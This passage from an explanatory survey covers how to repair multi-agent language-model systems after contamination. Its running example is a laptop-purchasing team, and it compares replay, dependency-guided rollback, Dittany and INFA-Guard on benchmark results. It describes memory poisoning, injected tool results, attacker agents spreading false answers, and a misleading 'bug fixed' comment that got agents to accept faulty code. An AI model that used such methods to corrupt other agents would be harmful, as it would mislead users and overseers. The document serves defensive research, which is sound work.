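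The saved state also has to be complete. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists five ways restoring an agent can go wrong, and the first is a checkpoint that leaves out part of the agent's internal state.

The second assumption is hard to meet when people take part. Suppose a manager read W's first report and replied, "Good, go ahead with all forty." The twin's manager would have read that the laptops exceed the budget and would probably have replied differently. A replay that reuses the original reply gives W an instruction that makes no sense after the correction. Yao and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee.

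In the worst case, the fastest exact repair takes T − τ + 1 steps, because none of the states saved from step τ onwards belongs to the twin and each run of F moves the repaired agent forward by only one step. If z arrives at step 15 of a 20-step run, replay covers steps 15 to 20, which is 6 steps instead of the 20 needed to start over. If nobody notices until step 40, replay takes 26 steps. If z arrives at step 1, replay takes as many steps as starting over.

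### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues compared repairs on 280 episodes adapted from three existing benchmarks. In each episode, the agent worked normally before receiving the unwanted content through its memory or a tool. It then used the content in an answer and, in some episodes, also in a summary or a plan. Every repair started from the same contaminated state. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the content later appeared in the agent's answer, its tool calls or its memory. The fifth column shows how much the agent's tool use differed from that of an agent that started over without the content, where 0 means no difference.

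| Repair | LongMemEval (personal facts) | ToolSandbox (tool results) | AgentDojo (office and travel tasks) | Difference in actions | Recomputed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 100 | 97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86 | 100 | 97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38 | 72 | 0 | 0.39 | 55 |
| Redact the source but keep summaries and plans | 84 | 94 | 39 | 0.33 | 200 |
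| Remove the source and everything derived from it, without replay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 36 |
| Source repair with replay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 133 |
| Start over without the content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference. The AgentDojo score of 0 makes telling the agent to forget look more effective than it is, because answering the test question there didn't require the content. Yao and colleagues tried six ways of drawing the content out, including asking the agent what it had been told to forget, and at least one worked in every episode they tested.

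Removing everything derived from the source stopped the leaks, but it left the agent without summaries and plans that its twin would have had. Only two methods, replay and starting over, produced an agent that matched the twin.

Another test measured unstated influence on an agent's choices. A user ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrew that preference, and the agent then had to choose between them. After the source was redacted, the agent still avoided the provider in 80% of episodes, although it never mentioned the old preference. An agent that had never heard the preference avoided the same provider in 32% of episodes, so the preference was behind only some of the first agent's choices. After replay, the rate was also 32%.

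Most of the saving from 1,235 tokens to 133 came from reusing cached work from before the content arrived, since starting over with that cache took 202 tokens. The rest depended on the researchers' software having information about which later turns were unrelated to the content. The researchers had designed half of the later turns to be unrelated. With no unrelated turns, replay took as many tokens as starting over with the cache.

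These experiments used one agent at a time and three small open models from 2024, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. A current model might more reliably obey an instruction to forget. But I don't expect a better model to make deletion work, because the content is still in the context it reads.

*ElephantAgent* (2026) describes ten more recent trials in which GPT-6 Astra read the history of an agent that had taken in an injected notice. The model identified the right step every time. The system then restored the last clean checkpoint, using a recovery command that took about two seconds. The trials did not include replay, so the agent would have to redo any useful work it did after that checkpoint.

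### From one agent to many

Yao and colleagues' agent has a single context, so everything it does from step τ onwards is suspect. The laptop agents have separate contexts, so more of their work is safe to keep. Even if B looked up the budget after S read the wrong price, B started in the same state and received the same inputs as it would have if S had been right, so its work can be kept for the same reason as the shared prefix. In a team, the suspect work is therefore the work in the downstream closure, rather than everything done after the error.

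Suppose the agents worked one at a time, in the order S, B, A, C, W. The minimum repair would be 5 − 1 + 1 = 5 steps if they all shared one context, but it is four with separate contexts. By the same reasoning, the repair in the fallacy case falls from 24 states to 19.

This only works if the dependency graph is complete. If all five agents read and write a shared notebook, B might have seen the price there, so its work is suspect unless a record of what B read shows otherwise. The assumptions also become harder to meet, because every agent's random choices have to match the original run, and so does the order in which messages arrive when agents run in parallel.

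Replay can also change which agents talk to each other. When A sees a total of $48,000, it might ask B whether the company has any other funds. The twin team would have had that conversation, but A never messaged B in the original run, so B is outside the closure, and PropGuard's procedure has no step for adding it. Designers of older repair systems ran into the same problem.

### Repair by re-execution in older systems

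Database researchers worked on this kind of repair in the early 2000s. Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu developed ways to recover from malicious transactions. Their methods traced which later transactions had read the corrupted data, directly or through other transactions, and undid those along with the malicious ones, while leaving unaffected transactions alone.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, extended the idea to a whole Linux computer and added re-execution. Their system, RETRO, records which programs read and wrote which files. Once an administrator identifies the attacker's action, RETRO replaces it with a harmless one, such as a program that does nothing. It restores the affected files and re-runs later actions in time order. If a re-run action reads or changes something new, RETRO adds that dependency to its graph. The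 laptop team would need this feature if A started talking to B.

RETRO also skips any action whose inputs turn out the same as before. For example, if an attacker adds an account to the password file and Alice logs in later, her login reads that file, but her own entry hasn't changed, so RETRO doesn't need to re-run her session. After one real attack, this check cut the number of processes to repair from 430 to 1. After another, the number fell only from 60 to 59, because nearly all the affected processes belonged to the attacker.

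RETRO repaired all ten attacks in its evaluation, six of them without human help. Its record-keeping slowed a conference-submission website by 35%, and by much more under heavier workloads.

*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a system that can repair a website without anyone finding the attack. An administrator fixes the faulty code, and Warp re-runs past requests that used it. Warp rules out requests that give the same result as before and repairs the rest, along with whatever depended on them, because they may have exploited the fault. A similar method might work for agents when the source is hard to find but the weakness is known, such as a prompt that let S trust any web page.

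*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, which is the closest to a multi-agent system. Aire repairs web services run by different organisations, so no central program can replay them all. Each service repairs its own records and sends corrected versions of its past messages to the others, which do the same when they are available. If different companies ran the laptop agents, W might for a while have both A's new total and C's approval of the old one. Each service also has to check who may request a repair, because an attacker could otherwise use a forged correction as another way to attack it.

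### What language models make harder

Agent developers use rollback but seldom measure how well it works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback in 27 of 435 works and no measurements of recovery. Methods from operating systems don't transfer directly, mainly because language models' outputs are random and the models are expensive to re-run.

Warp handles randomness by recording the random values a program used and supplying them again during the replay. This is less useful for a language model, because once its input changes, the same random numbers can lead to quite different text. RETRO's check for unchanged inputs also works less well. In the light-fixtures case, the honest agent that PropGuard flagged by mistake gave the same verdict after regeneration, but in different words. A program that compares text exactly would treat this as a change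 and re-run every agent that had read the verdict.

Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether a repair worked, since a failed team may succeed on a second attempt by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a replay method that reduces this problem. It returns the recorded result of every model and tool call up to the point of the repair, and it stops if a call doesn't match the record. The agents run live only from the repair onward, so earlier steps can't account for a different outcome. Chance in later steps still can, so one success is weak evidence, and it makes sense to repeat the run several times with and without the repair. If the team succeeds in nine of ten runs with the repair and three of ten without it, the repair is probably working.

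Each replayed state needs at least one model call, and any call can introduce a new error. If an agent makes an error in 2% of its calls, the 19 new responses in the fallacy case have a 32% chance of including at least one. Waiting time is less of a problem because agents in the same round can run in parallel. The replay would take roughly as long as the original three rounds, and the search and diagnosis would add to that.

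When an agent makes an honest mistake, there is nothing to remove from its input. If S read a correct page and hallucinated the $900, a replay gives it the same page, which it may misread again. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint with a memory of its previous attempts. This departs from the twin standard, since the twin would have no such memory, but a note telling S to reread the price carefully could well prevent a repeat. The note should leave out the $900, since mentioning it may lead S to use the wrong price again.

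## Choosing how much to replay

Yan and colleagues' PropGuard replays everything downstream of a source. This is cautious, but some of that work may not need redoing. Suppose A also noted that the laptop can run the company's software, and cited both S's message and the manufacturer's data sheet. The note is downstream of S, but the data sheet alone supports it. Or suppose W drafted an announcement to staff that mentions the $900 price. The draft is wrong, but the company doesn't need a new one to find out whether it can afford the laptops.

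Redoing sound work costs money and can turn a success into a failure. *Repair or Resample?* describes 54 runs in which a multi-agent system completed a web task. When the researchers ran each task three more times with the same settings, 85 of the 162 reruns failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks had at least one failure. The tasks were hard, and the systems had failed in about nine in ten of the original runs, so many of the 54 successes were probably lucky. Reruns of easier tasks should succeed more often.

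The same experiments tested full reruns as a repair, and up to three of them fixed 6.9% of 536 failed runs. A single intervention at a suspicious step, with the earlier steps held fixed, fixed 20.2%. Intervening at a random step fixed only 3.7%, so holding the earlier work fixed is not enough. The targeted intervention also included advice about what seemed to be wrong, and the experiments can't separate the effect of that advice from the choice of step.

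### Which affected work still has support

Dependency-guided rollback repair, from Wang and colleagues' work on faulty memories, tries to redo less than the whole closure. It keeps work supported by clean evidence that does not depend on the source, then replays only what the final answer needs. The method repairs a single agent with a lasting memory and takes as input the failed run, the memory store and a list of the faulty memories.

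From the typed dependency graph, the method first collects everything the faults may have affected:

A₀ = ⋃ Reach(r(m)), for every m in F

F is the set of faulty memories. r(m) is the step that wrote memory m, or m itself if the run contains no such step. Reach gives everything downstream of r(m). A₀ is designed to include more than necessary.

The next stage looks for work in A₀ that is worth keeping. A claim, plan, answer or memory change v has trusted support under this rule:

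TrustedSupport(v) ⇔ some p in Pred(v) is outside F ∪ A₀ and is not a user's message

Pred(v) is the evidence that v cites directly. v passes if it cites at least one memory, claim or tool result that the faults did not reach. Users' messages don't count because a request can prompt a claim without being evidence for it. Work inside A₀ doesn't count either, even if it has passed the check, so two affected claims can't pass just by citing each other. A tool call passes or fails with the plan that led to it.

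The rule keeps A's note about the company's software because the data sheet is clean. But the rule requires only one clean citation, even if that citation supports only part of the claim. In Wang and colleagues' example, a plan sets both a destination and a budget. The rule keeps the plan if a clean source supports the destination, even if the budget came from a faulty memory.

The laptop team could easily run into this problem. Suppose W recorded an intermediate claim that the purchase fits the budget, citing A's total and B's figure. A's total is contaminated, but B's figure is clean, so the false claim passes the check. The check also admits any memory as evidence unless someone has diagnosed it as faulty, so a fault that the diagnosis missed can keep other contaminated work in place.

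A stricter rule comes from truth maintenance, a 1970s technique for withdrawing conclusions when the reasons for them fail. In *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex*, Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues (2026) store each claim with one or more justifications, which are sets of evidence whose items support the claim only together. The claim stands if every item in at least one set stands.

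W's claim about the budget has one justification, which contains both A's total and B's figure, so the claim fails if the total is wrong. A's note about the software could have two justifications, S's message and the data sheet, and the data sheet alone would be enough to keep it. Keeping a claim while at least one justification holds is a better rule for a repair, but it requires a record of which pieces of evidence a claim needs together and which are alternatives. A plain list of citations doesn't show this.

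A system can also keep a claim but mark it as needing verification. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, do this when a memory that supported the claim goes out of date. The agent can still retrieve the claim, but with a lower priority than current information.

### What the method deletes and replays

Once it has checked for support, dependency-guided repair applies fixed rules to decide what happens to each item:

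- It deletes every memory on the list of faults.
- It keeps affected work that has trusted support.
- It quarantines an unsupported memory that the agent derived from others, but only if that memory repeats a specific detail of the fault, such as a number or a date. People can still inspect a quarantined memory, but the agent can't retrieve it.
- It invalidates every other unsupported step, so that later steps can't cite it.
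- It replays the invalid steps that could have influenced the final answer, along with any invalid steps that those depend on.

The quarantine rule matches patterns in the text, so it would catch a derived memory that gives the price as $900 but would probably miss one that calls the laptops affordable.

The method always writes a new final answer and re-runs any recorded step that wrote a faulty memory, even if these steps pass the support check. The faulty memory needs a correct replacement. The replay follows the original order and uses the cleaned memory store. The model can see its old tool calls and memory changes, but only as untrusted hints.

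In one of the paper's cases, a customer asked for the status of an order and its refund window. The agent had stored the correct window of 30 days, but a later update to its summary changed this to 45. The update's affected set contained 21 items, including four claims and four answers. The repair deleted the bad summary, re-ran the update and the steps behind the final answer, and gave the correct window. It kept four derived memories because they had other support. Some unsupported steps did not influence the answer, so the method invalidated them without redoing them.

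The replay must sometimes include a tool call. In another case, a poisoned memory gave one shop's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a competitor that charged $66.95. Deleting the memory left the agent without the correct price, so the repair called the price-comparison tool again to get it. None of the other repairs in the study fixed this case.

The method does not try to meet Yao and colleagues' standard for an exact repair. It invalidates some steps without redoing them, whereas an agent that had never seen the fault would have correct versions of those steps. This difference matters only if anyone needs those steps later.

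### Recovery, recurrence and cost

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases of shopping, travel booking and customer support, using GPT-4o. The faults they planted were poisoned memories, stale memories that should have been updated or deleted, memories belonging to another user, and summaries that no longer matched the facts. They kept only the cases in which the fault changed the final answer and affected at least one other item.

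Recovery is the share of cases in which the new answer contains all the expected facts and none of the false ones. Recurrence is the share of recovered cases that failed when the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again.

The strongest competitor was a model-judged repair, in which a language model reads the failed run and writes a repair plan. Another competitor, adapted from AgentTrace, replays from the step it ranks as most suspicious and leaves the faulty memories in place. The last column below estimates the share of all cases that received a lasting repair, calculated by multiplying recovery by the share of recovered cases that did not recur. The other columns are Wang and colleagues' results.

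| Repair | Recovery (%) | Recurrence (%) | Model calls per case | Lasting repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 4.03 | 33 |
| AgentTrace-style | 60.7 | 34.1 | 4.69 | 40 |
| Model-judged | 77.3 | 12.1 | 9.80 | 68 |
| Dependency-guided | 85.3 | 26.6 | 5.70 | 63 |
| Dependency-guided, without the support check | 88.0 | 26.5 | 6.51 | 65 |
| Dependency-guided, without the planner | 71.3 | 43.0 | 9.19 | 41 |
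| Dependency-guided, replaying nearly everything | 84.0 | 7.1 | 24.01 | 78 |

Dependency-guided repair recovered more cases than model-judged repair, with 42% fewer calls and about 12,700 tokens per case instead of 28,200. But its repairs were less likely to last, and model-judged repair produced slightly more lasting ones. The better choice therefore depends on whether anyone will use the agent's memory again.

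Failures recurred in 78.1% of the recovered stale-memory cases and in none of the recovered poisoned-memory cases. These rates imply that stale memories caused about 25 of the 34 recurrences, probably because deleting a stale fact does not supply the new one. The original agent can still find the new fact in the conversation when it answers again, but a fresh agent has only the memory store. If the repair never wrote the new fact there, the fresh agent will answer incorrectly.

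Broader replay mostly solved this problem. The version that replayed nearly everything re-ran about 76% of the original steps instead of 12%. Recurrence fell from 26.6% to 7.1%, while model calls rose from 5.70 to 24.01 and tokens rose to about 55,000. Recovery barely changed, so the extra work did little for the user's immediate answer. Its main benefit was a memory store that was safer to reuse.

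Replaying more does not always help. The version without the planner replayed every affected claim, plan, answer, tool call and memory change, which resembles PropGuard's replay of the whole closure. It recovered only 71.3% of cases and had the highest recurrence in the table. However, it also quarantined every derived memory, including sound ones, which may explain some of the poor results. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of replaying the whole closure.

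The support check had only a small effect. Without it, the method recovered four more cases, but it preserved 98.6% of the sound memories instead of 100% and used 14% more calls. The benchmark hardly tested the quarantine rule. Of 143 derived memories that the faults could have affected, 141 passed the support check, and the method quarantined none. Because the check is so lenient, the high pass rate is weak evidence that those memories were sound.

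The gap in recurrence also depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, recurrence was 9.1% for dependency-guided repair and 10.8% for model-judged repair. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 6.1% and 19.6%. Narrow replay is therefore not always less durable, and the GPT-4o figures probably overstate this weakness for current models. But recovery was lower with both newer models, at 73.3% for Gemini and 66.0% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues did not run the near-total replay with either of them, so the full trade-off between recurrence and cost is known only for GPT-4o.

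They also tested the method on 50 cases adapted from recorded procedural and navigation tasks, again with GPT-4o. Dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0% of these, the AgentTrace-style method 54.0% and model-judged repair 26.0%. Most cases had several faulty memories that reinforced each other. In one, the wrong name for a button appeared in the raw record of a web page, in a note based on it and in a stored answer. Recurrence was only 5.9%, but every fault in this set was a poisoned memory, the type that had not recurred in the main benchmark, so the test does not show that the method has overcome its problem with stale memories.

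All of these results depend on someone having already found the faulty memories. A real repair would start from an imperfect diagnosis, and the lenient support check would make any missed fault more harmful. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. The lead over model-judged repair in the main benchmark is 12 of 150 cases, so repeated runs might change its size.

### When there is no faulty source

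Dependency-guided repair needs a fault to start from, but some failures don't have one. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of planning a family's seven-day trip to three cities for at most $3,000. One agent chooses the cities, another finds accommodation and transport, and a third assembles the itinerary. The third agent picks accommodation for $2,880 and transport for $720. Both prices are correct, but they total $3,600.

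There is nothing to clean here, and replaying the last step wouldn't help. If the family keeps its transport, it has $2,280 left for accommodation, and none of the places found so far is both cheap enough and suitable for a family, so the team has to do new work.

Dittany prepares for this before the agents start by using a language model to turn the user's request and the application's code into a contribution graph. The graph lists what each subtask should produce, the conditions its result must meet and the later subtasks that need it. Ordinary code checks the conditions where it can, for example by adding up prices, and a language model checks the rest. Later subtasks can use the results that pass.

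When a result fails, the scope of the repair depends on whether the agent already has the inputs it needs:

- If it does, Dittany repairs that one action. It may retry it, correct an argument, recalculate a number or choose another tool. In the travel example, the accommodation search had earlier returned an incomplete response. Dittany ran the search again and kept the choice of cities.
- If it doesn't, Dittany revises the plan of work. For the overspent budget, it adds a new accommodation search and selects places costing $1,980. It then assembles the itinerary again with the same route and transport, for a total of $2,700.

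Unlike PropGuard's replay, Dittany can add work that was missing from the original run. It connects the new result to the unfinished work and checks whether that work is still suitable. If a check invalidates something Dittany had accepted earlier, Dittany also reassesses the work that used it.

But Dittany can't replace a search for contamination. Its checks compare results with the request and the available evidence, so it would probably miss the wrong laptop price, as C did, and reuse that price in any later repair.

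### What Dittany's repairs achieved

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 30 open-source applications built with six frameworks. Each application ran 300 tasks, 9,000 in all, on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The failures arose in ordinary use, without planted attacks.

The comparison included iterative rollback, which returns to the last checkpoint before a failure and runs the rest again. If that doesn't work, it tries an earlier checkpoint. The comparison also included Reflexion, which gives the system a written critique of its failed attempt before the next one. The token counts cover all 9,000 tasks and include some estimates.

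| Method | Tasks completed correctly (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.01 | 318.0 |
| Iterative rollback | 58.21 | 431.2 |
| Reflexion | 63.48 | 494.6 |
| Dittany, repairing single actions only | 52.54 | 325.9 |
| Dittany, revising the plan only | 69.17 | 451.4 |
| Dittany, both | 84.76 | 374.9 |

Dittany used 18% more tokens than no repair and 13% fewer than iterative rollback. Rollback used a third more tokens than no repair and barely improved accuracy.

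The comparison with rollback reflects differences in failure detection as well as in the scope of repair, because each method used its own checks. In a stock-analysis application, 279 of the unrepaired reports failed a requirement to include a measure of volatility. Dittany checked for this, and 276 of those tasks succeeded with Dittany, against five with rollback. Rollback would presumably have done better if its checks had also identified what was missing. Eight applications that each completed a third or fewer of their tasks without repair account for about 80% of Dittany's net gain. The benefit is therefore likely to be largest where an application regularly omits something that a program can check.

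Other results are more mixed. Dittany did worse than no repair on four of the 30 applications. Reflexion beat it on the applications built with LangGraph, by 86.2% to 77.3%. A method that supervises agents as they work beat it on those built with OpenAI's framework, by 77.9% to 69.7%.

Repair also put correct work at risk. Dittany succeeded on 2,838 tasks that had failed without repair, but failed on 431 that had succeeded without it. Some of those 431 failures may be due to chance, since the runs with and without repair were separate. False alarms may also have contributed, since about 12% of the runs that Dittany flagged contained no failure. Dittany also missed about a fifth of the runs that did contain one.

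The versions limited to one kind of repair give a fairer test of scope because they use the same checks as the full system. Repairing single actions alone was worse than doing nothing, possibly because an agent without the right inputs keeps producing results that fail the checks, whereas the unrepaired application might have reached an acceptable answer. Revising the plan alone raised accuracy but used more tokens than repairing actions alone or using both, perhaps because it planned new work for problems that a retry could have solved. Using both was more accurate than either alone. For these applications, it was better to begin with a small repair and widen it only when the inputs were inadequate.

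### When to replay narrowly or broadly

Narrow replay saves the most when the affected work forms a separate branch. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for changes users make to their requirements during a run, which raise the same question of what to redo. In an application with ten steps, starting over took 10.0 model calls on average, redoing everything after the earliest affected step took 7.8, and redoing only the affected steps took 4.4. All three gave correct results for the new requirements. Redoing only the affected steps saved nothing when a change affected the whole workflow.

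Narrow replay saved little waiting time, even when it saved calls. The application's median time was 719 milliseconds with a full restart and 669 with narrow replay. Removing calls shortens the wait only if other steps were waiting for them, so the main benefit is a lower bill.

The quality of the record limits how narrow a replay can safely be. REVISE widens its replay whenever it can't establish what a step used. In another test by Qi and colleagues, it redid 50.0% of the work with a complete dependency record, 81.7% with half of the record missing, and 100% with no record. Widening the replay when the record is incomplete is a sensible default for contamination too, given the danger of missing arrows.

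How much to replay also depends on how the agent stores its memory. The method in Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* replays only the steps that wrote contaminated memories and falls back on a full rollback when that would be unsafe. When memories were stored as separate entries, this took nine extra model calls, compared with 17 for rollback, and preserved the same share of useful facts. When the agent kept rewriting a running summary instead, the method fell back every time and saved nothing. The evidence is thin, because the comparison used a scripted agent and the test with a real model included only six repaired runs. But the difference makes sense, because once a summary has merged a false statement with true ones, every later version depends on both.

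Broad replay makes more sense when the state will be used again. If the company needs only one answer about the laptops, re-running A and W is enough, provided that the system marks C's check as invalid. C needs to run again only if the company will use C's notes for later purchases.

In Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o results, near-total replay took 18.3 more model calls per case and raised the share of lasting repairs from about 63% to 78%. That is roughly 120 extra calls for each additional lasting repair. Making that many calls would be excessive for a question that nobody will ask again, but worthwhile for a refund policy that an agent quotes to customers every day.

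## Correcting each affected agent separately

A replay needs a record of which work depended on the source, and it can require many model calls. Individual correction is meant to avoid both by rewriting each contaminated output directly. In the laptop team, an editor who knew the right price would change S's note to $1,200, A's total to $48,000, C's approval to match the new total, and W's conclusion to say the purchase exceeds the budget.

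A separate model can rewrite the replies of agents that seem infected, or edit messages before other agents receive them. Agents can also check one another's work, or a final agent can check the finished product. The option that takes the fewest resources is for an infected agent to notice the problem and correct itself.

### Challengers and inspectors

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested two simple methods in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. Challenger adds to every agent's role an instruction to question the results it receives from others. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and passes on a corrected version.

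The researchers tested both methods on a three-agent team that writes code. The team solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems in normal conditions, but only 43.3% when the researchers rewrote the coder's role so that it made subtle errors. Challenger alone raised the rate to 70.7%, Inspector alone to 74.4%, and the two together to 75.0%, which recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. In a second test, the researchers inserted errors directly into the coder's messages. The team then solved 40.9% of the problems without correction and 73.8% with both methods.

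Code suits this kind of checking because any agent can compare a program with the problem it is meant to solve. Even so, a comment saying that a bug had been fixed could lead agents in all six systems in the study to accept code that still contained it.

The laptop team would get less help, because an inspector that reads S's message to A sees a plausible price from a web page, and C has already checked A's work. To catch the error, the inspector or C would need separate evidence, such as the price on another page.

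### How INFA-Guard finds infected agents

Zhou and colleagues' INFA-Guard corrects only the agents it judges to be contaminated, and it treats attackers and infected agents differently. It defines the infected agents in round k as

Iₖ = { v ∉ V_atk : J(v, 0) = 1 and J(v, k) = 0 }

V_atk is the set of agents that the attacker controls directly. J(v, k) is 1 if agent v's reply in round k is right or resists the attack, and 0 if the attack has succeeded. So an infected agent is one that began with a good answer and later gave it up. This definition suits a debate in which every agent answers before hearing from the others, but it doesn't fit A, C and W, because they never had the right price.

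Zhou and colleagues tested whether infected agents still matter after a defence has dealt with the attackers. They let attackers start the spread in one round, then compared a defence that handled only the attackers with one that also handled the infected agents. By the third round, the attack success rate was higher under the attackers-only defence, by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks, because the infected agents had kept passing the contamination on.

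INFA-Guard's detector turns replies and messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each agent, it uses the latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average so far. The change is useful because an infected agent switches position, while an attacker may argue for the same thing throughout. A graph neural network combines these features with those of neighbouring agents and gives each agent separate probabilities of being an attacker and of being infected.

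The detector also uses the fact that infection arrives in messages, so an infected agent must have at least one neighbour that is an attacker or infected. During training, it pays this penalty for each agent v:

P_inf(v) × (1 − max P_atk(u))² × (1 − max P_inf(u))²

P_inf and P_atk are the probabilities that an agent is infected and that it is an attacker, and each maximum is over v's neighbours u. Suppose the detector gives an agent a 0.8 probability of being infected, and the highest value of each probability among its neighbours is 0.1. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.52. If one neighbour instead has a 0.9 probability of being an attacker, the penalty falls to less than 0.01. The detector therefore learns to avoid labelling an agent as infected when none of its neighbours is likely to be infected or an attacker.

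INFA-Guard applies the same idea at run time. If an agent looks infected but has no neighbour flagged as contaminated, INFA-Guard checks how far the agent is from any known attacker and whether its infection score is rising. It clears the agent if it is more than two links away and its score is flat. Otherwise, INFA-Guard assumes it missed a contaminated neighbour and labels the most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or infected. It does the same when the score of an apparently clean agent starts to rise, so it can detect a hidden attacker from its effect on other agents.

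The rule works better for attacks than for accidental errors. If S hallucinated the laptop price, no other agent infected it, so S may not have a contaminated neighbour. INFA-Guard might then fail to flag S, or flag an agent that made no error.

### Replacing attackers and rewriting replies

After each round, INFA-Guard replaces every agent it classifies as an attacker with a copy of the agent it scores as least likely to be one. The copy includes that agent's model, role, memory and tools. Replacing agents keeps the communication links in place, and it worked better than removing them in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

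A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) rewrites an infected agent's latest reply. It receives the question, the reply and the other agents' messages, with a warning that some of them may be wrong. It is told to remove misleading content, keep what is useful and give the correct answer. The other agents read the new version in the next round.

Replacing a compromised agent with a copy of a clean one makes sense when all the agents answer the same question. In the laptop team, replacing S with a copy of B would leave two budgeting agents and none to look up prices. A trusted copy of S's original setup would be a better substitute.

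Rewriting the reply also leaves the infected agent's memory and received messages unchanged, so they can mislead it again. Similarly, summaries and plans kept their influence after redaction in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

### What INFA-Guard achieved

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with Challenger and Inspector on random graphs. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after three rounds. Every defence that needed its own language model used GPT-4o.

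| Agents' model and type of attack | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt (commonsense questions) | 59.3 | 45.9 | 26.9 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool | 67.5 | 27.7 | 24.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory | 38.3 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompt (commonsense questions) | 79.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, tool | 14.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
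| Qwen3-235B, memory | 44.0 | 54.3 | 34.0 | 8.7 |

Challenger and Inspector did much worse here than on code, and Challenger made the memory attack on Qwen more successful. This may be because asking agents to challenge one another gives attackers another chance to argue. INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every row, although it did less well in a later test by Yan and colleagues.

Some of its success probably comes from the rewriting model, GPT-4o, which can already answer many commonsense questions by itself. But Inspector used the same model, so this can't explain the whole difference.

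INFA-Guard also used few extra tokens, adding 7% to the agents' input tokens and 9% to their output tokens. Inspector, which has to read every message, added 227% and 75%.

Zhou and colleagues then used the same detector, without retraining it, on larger groups:

| Agents | Defence | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 15.1 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| 20 | INFA-Guard | 9.0 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
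| 50 | None | 13.3 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| 50 | INFA-Guard | 10.2 | 9.6 | 9.2 |

INFA-Guard stopped the growth in both groups and roughly halved the final rate. Zhou and colleagues describe the fall from 10.2% to 9.2% among 50 agents as self-healing, but the difference is only half an agent. The repair contained the contamination but did not remove it, since between four and five agents were still giving bad answers at the end.

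Training the detector requires labelled examples of attacks, and the ones used were synthetic. The detector also has to observe at least one round before it can act, and by then some agents may already have used the bad content.

### What individual correction avoids

Correcting agents separately is attractive mainly because it works with an incomplete record. INFA-Guard needs a record of who can message whom and what they said, but not of which message an agent relied on. If the arrow from S to A were missing from the dependency graph, a replay would skip A, but an inspector with the right price could still find and correct A's total of $36,000.

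Contamination from several sources is also no harder to correct this way. In the earlier example, A receives the wrong price and also has a poisoned memory about the number of laptops, but PropGuard's rule treats only S as a source. An editor who examines A's output directly can correct both errors if evidence for the right price and quantity is available.

Corrections can also run in parallel. In the debate about the "appeal to joy" fallacy, replay and cleaning produced 19 new responses over three successive rounds. Correcting only the eight final answers would take eight rewrites, which could all run at the same time. The agents' histories would still contain the wrong answers from earlier rounds, but this might not matter if nobody used the agents again.

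Finally, the editor can often reuse tool results that an agent already has. A replay may have to call the tools again, which costs money and can give a different result. Some tools also change things outside the system, so calling one twice might, for example, place a second order.

### When some corrections fail

To leave no contaminated state in the laptop team, an editor has to correct four outputs: those of S, A, C and W. Suppose each correction succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four succeed is

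0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

So about a third of these repairs would leave at least one error behind. With eight outputs, the chance of a complete repair falls to 43%.

Source repair also has several steps that can fail, but most of them are ordinary work. As an illustration, if cleaning S succeeds 90% of the time and each of the three replayed agents makes a mistake 2% of the time, the whole repair succeeds about 85% of the time. This assumes that the search has correctly identified S as the source. If it picks A instead, the replay may fix nothing, while individual correction could still fix some of the outputs.

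The assumption that corrections succeed or fail independently is also a strong one, because an editor will probably fail on all four outputs if it lacks the right price and may well succeed on all four if it has it. Giving every editor the same verified facts should therefore help more than giving each one better instructions.

Separate corrections can conflict even when each looks reasonable. One editor might change A's total to $48,000 while another, working from the old messages, leaves C's approval of $36,000 unchanged. W would then have a corrected total and an approval that contradicts it. In a replay, C would read A's new total before writing its approval.

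### How corrected agents become infected again

A corrected agent goes back to reading messages from its neighbours, and it can pick up the false claim again if one of them still holds it. Similarly, Yan and colleagues repair sources instead of treating each harmful state independently, because a contaminated source can keep supplying errors to later work.

Epidemiologists have a standard model for diseases that people can catch again after recovering, called the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model. Written for the infected share of a group, i, the equation in *Investigating the Trade-off between Infections and Social Interactions* (2024) is

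di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

β is the rate of spread and γ is the rate of recovery. The first term gives new infections, which need both an infected sender and a clean recipient. The second gives recoveries. If β is larger than γ, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β. Otherwise, it falls to zero.

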